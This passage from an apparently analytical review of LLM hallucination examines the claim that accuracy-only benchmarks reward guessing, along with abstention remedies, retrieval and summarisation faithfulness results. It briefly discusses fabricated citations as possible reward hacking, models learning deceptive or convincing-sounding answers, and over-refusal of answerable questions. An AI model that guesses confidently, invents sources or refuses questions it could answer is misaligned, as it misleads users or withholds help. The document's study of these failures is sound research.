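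That run also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, it answered 36.8 per cent of the questions and got 43 per cent of those right. With the instruction, it answered a further 61.7 per cent, which raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. If its success rate on the questions it had originally answered stayed roughly the same, about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right.

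### From the preprint to *Nature*

The article appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new title makes a narrower claim about evaluation instead of offering to explain hallucination in general, and the claims in the text narrowed too. The preprint's abstract says that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty", and that only changing how existing benchmarks are scored can address the problem. The *Nature* version says that further progress "may depend as much on what we measure as on what we build".

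The published article keeps the preprint's theorems, renumbered, and the same ten benchmarks. It mainly adds experiments, namely the new run of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and a test of four frontier models with stated scoring rules. In December 2025 Vempala (2025), one of the four authors, still described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The article also renames the proposed remedy from "explicit confidence targets" to "open rubrics" and corrects the penalty for a 75 per cent confidence threshold, which the preprint gave as 2 although its own formula gives 3.

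Three of the authors were at OpenAI when they did the work, and Vempala is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A reader might reasonably be wary when a company that sells chatbots attributes their errors partly to tests that other people run. But the criticism also applies to OpenAI, which has published accuracy scores for GPQA, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam and several other benchmarks on the list.

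The proposed scoring doesn't obviously favour OpenAI's own models. In the *Nature* version's SimpleQA results under ordinary prompts, GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy, 0.49 to 0.37. When each wrong answer loses a point, Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead, 0.07 to 0.05. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads on both measures. The comparison used default settings and was not controlled.

### How much the scores explain

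Kalai and colleagues prove that binary grading rewards guessing. The claim that this reward is an important reason real models guess is an inference, and there is much less evidence for it. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that evaluations influence developers' decisions, but neither version of the paper has data on those decisions, such as a record of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower.

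The *Nature* experiments give this step some indirect support. A simple technique that made models abstain when two of their own answers disagreed reduced errors in all four frontier models, but also reduced their accuracy. A developer who judged the technique by accuracy would drop it. The experiments don't show whether developers judge such techniques that way.

GPT-5-mini suggests that benchmarks that reward guessing don't always force developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released it in August 2025, before the preprint and before any of the leaderboards in question could have responded to it. The company accepted lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini's in return for far fewer errors, even though developers often quote accuracy as the headline figure for this test. This is consistent with the preprint's description of reducing hallucination under current benchmarks as "an uphill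 battle", which implies that it is difficult but possible.

The timing also fits the incentive explanation poorly. The grading of major benchmarks hardly changed during 2025, but the behaviour of OpenAI's small reasoning models changed a great deal. On PersonQA, o3-mini seems to have declined to answer most questions and o4-mini few. The successor to o4-mini went back to declining about half of the questions on SimpleQA. A constant incentive can't explain changes in both directions. It could explain why guessing keeps returning when developers don't work against it, which is a weaker but still useful claim.

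A direct test would train the same model twice, choosing among candidate versions by accuracy in one case and by a score that penalises wrong answers in the other, and then compare how often the two chosen versions hallucinate. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a large model.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of incentive and ability, using invented references as its test case. It notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Models are unlikely to have memorised the obscure works, so if inability were the only cause, they should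 invent references about as often for those questions as for the ones with no correct citation.

Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The clearest result was that asking for citations raised fabrication 47.8 percentage points more in models with fine-tuning or later training than in base models. Rewarding answers that look well supported would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary instruction-following, because fine-tuned models try to supply whatever the prompt requests. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven" and says that proof would require changing the reward during training.

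Another part of the study points to an incentive unrelated to leaderboards. A preference model trained only on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the works existed, preferred the output of the further-trained models 86 per cent of the time, mainly because it had more citations. Human raters in a hurry might well prefer it for the same reason.

### Users who prefer an answer

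Models might learn to state guesses as facts even if benchmarks did not reward guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) presents the benchmark argument alongside DeVilling's argument that training on human feedback rewards fluent assertions over justified ones. The surveys had already reported that raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. If customers share this preference, developers would have a commercial reason to build models that always answer, even if every leaderboard penalised errors.

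WildBench's low marks for unhelpful responses may simply reflect users' preference for answers. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and many people would find such an assistant tiresome even if its refusals were sensible. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. But they don't estimate how much of the pressure to guess comes from benchmarks and how much from users, so we can't tell how much hallucination would remain if leaderboards were reformed.

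### An objection from architecture

The most direct published attack on the incentive explanation is *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), which argues that hallucination comes from the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, and that incentives affect only its surface form. On this view, a transformer models associations between words and has no access to the world the words describe. Where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits the pattern. The paper also argues that a transformer cannot choose to withhold an answer, because it only produces the next token, and that its probabilities reflect how common a phrase is, not whether the model has the relevant information.

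The first half of this is close to what Kalai and colleagues say about pretraining, which Ackermann and Emanuilov largely pass over when they present the incentive account as a claim about rewards alone. The second half is wrong because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, so a system that must always produce tokens can still abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce the phrase, but they deny that it can tell when the phrase is appropriate. GPT-5-mini's results contradict them. Its success rate on questions it chose to answer was more than four times its rate on questions it had to be told to answer, which would not have happened if it had no usable signal of its own ignorance.

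Their experiments used an external program, which they call a Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured database and makes the model abstain when the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence that an outside check can work where the facts have already been compiled. It doesn't rule out other ways to reduce hallucination, and it can't show that incentives have no effect, because a filter that blocks all false answers hides any difference in how often the underlying model produces them.

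A weaker version of the objection still holds. Changing the score can teach a model to act on the uncertainty it can detect, but it gives the model no new facts and may do little about mistakes the model makes with full confidence. The *Nature* article's main reference list doesn't include the rebuttal, although the article restates the opposing view, that hallucination is not "an inherent LLM deficiency".

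*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions more successfully. It holds that theoretical limits and flawed data produce some rate of hallucination, which scoring then amplifies. The eight benchmarks it names as examples of binary grading are all among Kalai and colleagues' ten, so they are not an independent count. Its account of how the causes fit together still matches the evidence better than incentives or architecture alone.

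### A cause outside the model

The scoring argument is compatible with the surveys' list of causes. Huang and colleagues say that fine-tuning can leave a model unable to decline a question, and Kalai and colleagues offer a reason why a developer might leave that fault in place, or even prefer the model that has it. The *Nature* article cites Huang and colleagues as its first reference, for the explanations that earlier work had offered.

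The survey describes benchmarks accurately but incompletely. Benchmarks do measure hallucination, some of them well, but accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that is often wrong from one that often admits ignorance. Huang and colleagues could have said so in 2024, because the idea of penalising errors goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and Ji and colleagues' survey had covered such penalties for language models. The further claim that ordinary leaderboards help hallucination persist was not fully stated until September 2025. Leaderboards belong on the list of causes as a probable contributor, though the size of their effect is unknown.

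## Abstention as a remedy: penalties, stated scoring rules and new rewards

If models guess because a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", an obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers more. A developer can do this in the training reward or in the scores used to compare finished models. The surveys mostly discuss training.

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuned models cannot refuse a question, but they describe research on this problem as limited, and most of their remedies for alignment faults address sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues go further in *Siren's Song*. They compare two ways of training a model to decline to answer and prefer the one that uses reinforcement learning.

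### Teaching refusal by example

The simpler way to teach abstention is to add fine-tuning examples whose response is something like "Sorry, I don't know". The Moss project published training data with such examples, and Zhang and colleagues observed that models tuned on this kind of data could learn to refuse some questions. They object to relying on this method because the habit generalises poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question, and because the examples reflect what the annotator didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model doesn't know.

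The second objection is harder to fix with more data. If an annotator writes "I don't know" in answer to a question about Bolivian tax law that the model could have answered from its pretraining, the example teaches the model to withhold a correct answer.

The opposite mistake is to train a model on correct answers that it never learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues already count this as a cause of hallucination. Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder, discussed it in a talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. The technology news site The Decoder reported that he expected the problem to be worse when developers fine-tune a small model on ChatGPT's responses, because the small model has less knowledge than ChatGPT.

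### Schulman's reward

Schulman proposed using fine-tuning to show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right, so no annotator has to guess what the model knows.

Hedging is never the best choice under the example values that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, but a small change would fix that. If a hedged error lost 1 point instead of 2, and a hedged correct answer still earned 0.5, a hedged answer with probability p of being right would average 1.5p − 1 points, and a confident answer 5p − 4. Abstaining would then be best when p is below about 67 per cent, hedging between 67 and 86 per cent, and answering confidently above that.

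In 2023 any such table was hard to use in practice because OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, in which a person picks the better of two responses. The Decoder reported that this gives no useful signal of how much better one response is than another, and Schulman's scheme depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. A ranking that puts correct answers above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above errors, fits an error penalty of 0.1 as well as one of 4. Yet the first penalty implies answering when confidence is above 9 per cent, and the second when it is above 80 per cent. Human raters also lack the information to check some claims, and Schulman said that they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right".

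Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes much of this obstacle, at least for questions with a known answer, because the developer can set any reward for each outcome of the automatic check. Developers can therefore conveniently reward abstention in the same kind of training that weakened it in the experiments on open models.

In a January 2024 summary of *Siren's Song*, the survey by Zhang and colleagues, co-author Leyang Cui wrote that reinforcement learning can guide models to decline questions beyond their capacity, but can also make them too cautious. This was 20 months before the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. The survey presents the penalty as a training reward and does not propose telling the model what the penalty is.

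### What a penalty changes during training

In the earlier example, a model attempts a hard problem eight times, abstaining in four attempts, answering correctly in one and wrongly in three. A right-or-wrong reward made it more likely to answer. With Schulman's values for confident answers, the correct answer earns 1, each wrong answer −4 and each abstention 0, so the rewards total −11 and average −1.375. Each abstention is therefore 1.375 above the average, the correct answer is 2.375 above it, and each wrong answer is 2.625 below it. These differences add up to +5.5 for the four abstentions and −5.5 for the four answers, so the model becomes more likely to abstain, although the correct attempt is still reinforced more than any other.

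The penalty does nothing if the model never abstains. If all eight attempts are wrong, each earns −4 and the average is −4, so an algorithm that compares attempts with their average has nothing to reinforce. A single abstention among the eight would score 3.5 points above the average and be strongly reinforced. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, which is a good reason for Schulman's first step, the fine-tuning examples. A model like o4-mini, which declined about 1 per cent of SimpleQA questions in one of OpenAI's runs, would produce few abstentions to learn from unless developers prompted it or fine-tuned it first.

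Song and colleagues' experiment avoided that problem, because their prompts allowed the model to reply "I don't know" and the Qwen model already refused some questions before training. It refused far more often when its training set included unanswerable problems than after standard training. But nobody can solve an unanswerable problem, so a developer can label it without knowing anything about the model. Recognising that a question omits a necessary number is a different skill from recognising that you have forgotten somebody's birthday. Schulman's penalty addresses the second skill, because the reward on an answerable question depends on how often the particular model being trained gets it right.

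Evidence from large models is less specific about the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI used synthetic examples of hallucination to train GPT-4's reward model, and that subsequent reinforcement learning raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30 to 60 per cent. This gain does not measure how well GPT-4 learned to decline to answer. OpenAI later trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not complete a task, which is closer to the proposal and sharply reduced deceptive responses on similar tasks.

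Zhang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline holds up, though the evidence is stronger for unanswerable problems and impossible tasks than for facts the model doesn't know. Huang and colleagues were right about forced answers but gave too little space to the remedy Schulman had already proposed.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A reward with fixed values trains a model to be equally cautious on every question. Under Schulman's reward, a confident answer needs an 80 per cent chance of being right, whether the question is about an acronym or the number of people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues instead propose evaluating models with open rubrics, which state the scoring rule with each question and allow it to vary between questions.

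The examiner can state the rule as a penalty for errors, L, or as partial credit for abstaining, t. The two are equivalent when t = L/(1 + L). With partial credit, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, and this rescaling does not change which response is best. Kalai and colleagues mostly used partial credit because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75 per cent of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure, whereas finding the same threshold from a 3-point penalty requires some algebra. A small test with the penalty wording gave similar results.

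Vempala calls the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below the target for that context. The model doesn't have to report a probability, so an examiner only needs to see which questions it answers and how many of those answers are right.

Kalai and colleagues extend the old idea of penalising errors by telling the model the scoring rule and proposing to use it in the benchmarks that developers already care about. A hidden penalty favours models whose default caution happens to roughly match what the examiner wanted. A model that is told the rule can guess freely in one test and abstain more often in the next.

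### The two-answer filter

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was a filter in which the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the filter returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

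They ran it in February 2026, with default settings and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The documentation for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so the GPT-5 figures may belong to the later model. This matters little for the effect of the filter, which is measured by comparing each model with itself.

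The table shows results for questions that did not mention scoring, as percentages of all questions. The article reports scores for the same responses at penalties of 0 and 1. The difference between those scores is the share of wrong answers, and the share declined is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total. Each derived figure may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

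| Model | Correct, wrong, declined | The same with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

The filter reduced accuracy for every model. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would welcome that change, but it lowered plain accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent.

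The filter lowers scores when errors carry no penalty, but raises them under any reasonable penalty. The break-even penalty per error is 7/30 of a point (about 0.23) for GPT-5, and about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. At L = 1, all four models score higher with the filter, and would do so even if nobody told them about the penalty. The next table, which uses a penalty of 1 throughout, separates the effect of the filter from the effect of stating the rule.

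| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the filter raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helps the other three models. But the filter helps mainly because of the penalty. For GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain is larger when the rule is hidden, probably because a model that knows the rule has already declined some of the questions the filter would have caught. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain is 0.09 either way.

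Stating the rule has a separate benefit, seen best in Grok 4, whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.22 with no filter and no new training. The model already had some usable information about which answers were doubtful, but it did not act on it until the question stated the rule. This is further evidence against the view that a transformer has no way to determine when to abstain.

The rankings also illustrate the problem with hidden penalties. Claude Opus 4.5 comes second when the penalty is hidden and last when the rule is stated. It declines a third of the questions by default, which suits a one-point penalty, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 answer nearly everything unless told the rule. A leaderboard with a hidden penalty would still rank the models in that order, although the differences are small and the comparison between models was not controlled.

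Kalai and colleagues also report that the technique helps at a penalty of zero once the rule is stated, but this is true only of a modified version. A model told to make its best guess should never abstain, so they replaced the filter with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and the largest gain was 0.02. An accuracy leaderboard with an open rubric would therefore reward picking the better answer, but would give a developer no reason to build the version that abstains. The technique also requires extra computation, since it needs a second answer and a judgment for each question.

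### Larger penalties

When the rule deducted 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not enough.

The average score is below zero at L = 3 only if fewer than 75 per cent of the attempted answers are right, and at L = 9 only if fewer than 90 per cent are. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would answer only when its chance of being right was above the threshold, so its score over thousands of questions should not fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues call a negative score strong overconfidence, but a model could also get one by judging its chances correctly and then failing to apply the rule. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. Asking each model for a probability before it decides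 whether to answer would help, because the examiner could compare that probability with both the outcome and the decision.

Even with the filter, GPT-5 gave about 14 wrong answers per 100 questions when no rule was stated, because the model had made the same mistake twice or its judging step had accepted two answers that differed. About 75 per cent of the answers that passed the filter were right, which gives a score of about zero at L = 3. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 87 per cent, still too low to break even at L = 9. Comparing two samples from one model catches unstable guesses but misses errors the model makes consistently, so an application that needs 90 per cent reliability needs another check as well.

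### Adoption

OpenAI argues that adding a few uncertainty-aware tests is not enough and that the main scoreboards have to change. There has been some progress on adding such tests, but there is little sign of change in the main scoreboards. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The questions may not state this penalty, and the score appears in a developer's own report. One of the leaderboards they examined, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025, so its scoring will not change.

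SimpleQA is a discouraging precedent. It records abstentions separately, but developers often quote its plain accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. A benchmark that provides the data for a better score can still have little effect if people keep comparing models by accuracy.

Converting an existing test only requires adding a sentence to each prompt and changing how the score is calculated. This works best where each question has one short answer. Schulman had pointed out that long responses usually mix true and false statements, and that the only fault may be one error in 100 lines of code. A rule for scoring answers as correct, wrong or declined doesn't cover such responses. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are deliberately simple and leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

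### Over-refusal

A model can also decline to answer too often. Zhang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may cause this when helpfulness and honesty are poorly balanced, which they attribute to badly designed rewards or poor data for the reward model. In their example, from July 2023, a user asks ChatGPT to introduce a film called *The Only Thing*, also known as *Four Flaming Days*. ChatGPT describes it as a captivating drama about a young woman named Emily who returns to her home town during a crisis. When the user asks for the film's genre, ChatGPT replies that it is not aware of any such film.

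ChatGPT's first reply names no director, actor or year, and its plot could belong to hundreds of films, so ChatGPT may well have invented it from the title. It is therefore doubtful that in the second reply ChatGPT refused a question it could answer correctly, as Zhang and colleagues believe. If the first reply was invented, that was the real fault, and the refusal was the better response. A refusal is excessive only if the model would probably have been right, which one can rarely tell from a single conversation.

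Open rubrics make it possible to estimate how many of the questions a model declines it could have answered. The examiner asks the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess, and compares the results. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when the rule gave it no reason to abstain. It had declined about 33 per cent of the questions, so it would have got roughly 27 per cent of those right, or more if it still declined some when told to guess. The same comparison gives about 9 per cent for GPT-5-mini. These estimates assume that the instruction did not change how well each model did on the questions it already answered.

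Whether Claude Opus 4.5 was too cautious depends on the penalty. An answer with a 27 per cent chance of being right is worth giving only when the penalty for an error is less than about 0.37 points, so on average the model was right to decline at L = 1 and wrong to decline when errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini's refusals were sensible at any penalty above about 0.1. Even where declining was right on average, a model may have declined some questions it was quite likely to get right.

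Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold and that tests without a stated rule are closer to real conversations. So a model could do well on every test that states its scoring rule and still guess when a parent asks about a medicine dose. The researchers suggest that tests with hidden, context-specific scores could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though assessing different harms is difficult. A company that builds a medical or legal service on a model could put a threshold in its standing instructions, and the model's ability to follow a stated rule would then be useful. The developer of a general chatbot still has to choose a default threshold, and any default will be too cautious for some questions and too bold for others.

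## Retrieval, self-checking and decoding as remedies

A penalty for errors can teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but it can't supply the fact. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al.) presents retrieval, which can supply it, as a remedy for gaps in a model's knowledge. The survey also describes remedies that need no outside documents, such as having a model check its own draft, editing the parameters that store a fact, or using a decoding rule that favours words more likely to be true.

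They value retrieval because it works in any field and because a developer can swap one collection of documents for another without retraining the model. Their main warning is about irrelevant documents. In one example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, which a model should already know. The system searches anyway, finds a passage about high altitudes and answers 95°C. Huang and colleagues add that a model can also stray from the documents it retrieves, so it may misreport a fact even after finding it.

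### Search and missing facts

For short factual questions, search has almost solved the first problem. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55 per cent of SimpleQA correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reaches 95.1 per cent with web search. About 3 per cent of the questions are faulty, so there is little left to gain. A search version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scores 90 per cent, so web access matters far more than reasoning on this kind of question. That fits Huang and colleagues' view that retrieval can remedy faults in data, since SimpleQA includes many questions whose answers the models never learned.

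Search can reduce hallucination less on topics that appear often in models' training data. OpenAI tested seven of its models on long answers with browsing disabled. The average hallucination rate (apparently a share of claims) ranged from 0.8 to 5.9 per cent on questions about well-known concepts and from 3.7 to 37.7 per cent on biographies.

Google DeepMind (2025) scores memory and search separately in its FACTS benchmarks. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35 per cent on questions answered from memory and by 55 per cent on questions that require search. These are relative reductions on a developer's own test, but they suggest that Google's models improved faster at using search than at answering from memory.

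### Harder questions with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because quizzes like SimpleQA had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looks up the source, reads the full text where it can, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

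The hallucination rates in the table are percentages of checked claims, except for coding, where they are percentages of whole responses. A coding response fails if it contains any invented package, function or argument. The average therefore mixes two kinds of rate.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
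| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut the average by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude Opus 4.5. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. Some of the legal questions resemble bar exam problems, where the difficulty may lie in applying a familiar rule, which search does little to help with.

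A true statement fails if the cited page doesn't support it, so a rate of 30 per cent doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the claims were false. This standard is stricter than most users would apply, but it is useful because a reader who follows such a citation won't find evidence for the claim there.

### Finding a source and reporting it

In one failed claim in HalluHard, the model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the quiz covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change. A judge that only checked whether the paper existed would have passed this claim.

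For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references and unsupported content separately. Subtracting the rate of wrong references from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose cited source is correct but doesn't support them.

| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
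| The same with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also helped the models report sources accurately. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from about 66 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from about 74 to 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2, the share of all claims that misreport a correctly cited source still barely changed, because search also gave the model many more correct references to misreport.

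Some of this reflects limited access to sources rather than careless reading. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, while the judge could. A model that has seen only an abstract may fill in the rest from memory. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT more research papers, so Claude Opus 4.5 may owe part of its lead to choosing sources it could read in full.

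The judge is another source of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten responses, all in the research domain. The judge agreed with the annotators' consensus on 97.0 per cent of references but only 87.9 per cent of content decisions, on which the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Errors of that size could shift the levels in the table by several points, but they are unlikely to account for a fall from 84 to 30 per cent.

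Both models now have successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The survey's claim that retrieval reduces errors from missing knowledge still holds, for reasoning models as well as older ones. Huang and colleagues had already warned that the remaining errors would include answers the retrieved documents don't support.

### Summaries and the DeepSeek comparison

Summarisation isolates the second problem, because the model is given the text and doesn't have to look anything up. The best-known test comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-based AI services and software for detecting hallucinations. For its leaderboard, each model summarises a set of articles, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, grades the summaries. The hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that HHEM flags.

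Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3 per cent for the reasoning model R1, against 3.9 per cent for V3, the ordinary model it is based on. The press covered the result, including Semafor in *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, added two more pairs to the DeepSeek and OpenAI comparisons.

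| Ordinary model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

All four reasoning models did worse, but by very different margins. The old leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, so o1 and GPT-4o differ by about nine summaries, and the Gemini models by about five.

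The choice of judge matters even more. When Vectara replaced HHEM with pairs of general language models, R1's hallucination rate fell to between 3.1 and 4.4 per cent and V3's to between 2.0 and 3.0 per cent. R1's rate was still higher, but about 1.5 times V3's instead of nearly 4 times. For OpenAI's models the order reversed, with o1 doing better than GPT-4o. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say that reasoning makes models less faithful.

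Human annotators helped to explain the disagreement. Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one DeepSeek model's summary and cleared the other's, and had five people review both. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's were benign, meaning that general knowledge supported the information R1 had added. For example, R1 called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show when the article hadn't mentioned the country, and wrote that police had found cannabis when the article mentioned only plants in a "grow house". Without the benign cases, R1 had 13 summaries with hallucinations and V3 had 12.

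These counts can't give an overall rate, because Vectara picked articles on which HHEM had rated the models differently. They suggest that much of R1's excess consists of true additions. The language-model judges mostly didn't flag such additions. With a simple prompt, one judge agreed with the annotators on only 14 per cent of R1's summaries, against 88 per cent for HHEM. Vectara, which sells HHEM, presents this as a reason to use it.

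In Ji and colleagues' terms, R1's additions are extrinsic hallucinations. They do little harm in a news summary, and some readers may welcome them. They would be more worrying in a summary of a medical record, because a detail from the model's memory looks the same as one from the record, and the next detail added from memory may be false.

Vectara also tested whether R1's chain of thought was the cause. It gave V3 the chains R1 had written for the same articles and asked V3 to use them in its summaries. V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 per cent. Writing out reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause the additions. R1's training remains a likelier explanation, although the experiment doesn't identify which part of it.

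### How far to trust the leaderboard

HHEM is weak at detecting hallucinations in harder material. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), from Vectara and the University of Waterloo, tested its open version on four collections of human-labelled summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of clean ones that it passes.

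The leaderboard's judge flags only 3.9 per cent of V3's summaries, so it must be passing nearly all of the clean ones. If its balanced accuracy there were also about 66 per cent, it would be catching only about a third of the hallucinated ones. It may catch more, because one of the four collections consists of articles on which HHEM and other detectors had disagreed. Even so, published rates of 1 or 2 per cent are probably too low, and small differences between models mean little.

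Tamber and colleagues got better results by showing a language model other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors, before asking it to judge a new one. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the hardest collection reached 84.0 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for HHEM. The method only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles in late 2025. The new edition has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. A commercial version of HHEM does the grading. Among prominent reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent.

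This pattern is suggestive, but the new edition doesn't pair reasoning models with the models they came from, so the models also differ in size, style and training. A model that includes more detail in a summary also has more chances to add something the article doesn't support. Reasoning models didn't always do badly on the old articles, either. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed a rate of 0.8 per cent for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-4o in the earlier comparison.

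*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong study, ranked the models differently. It tested 37 models in Chinese on factuality and faithfulness, and GPT-5's thinking version came first. A combined ranking can hide a weakness in one of the two, so this doesn't refute Vectara's result for GPT-5, but it makes it hard to argue that reasoning models are generally less faithful. The evidence against R1 is stronger, because every judge Vectara tried ranked it below V3.

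### Checking a draft

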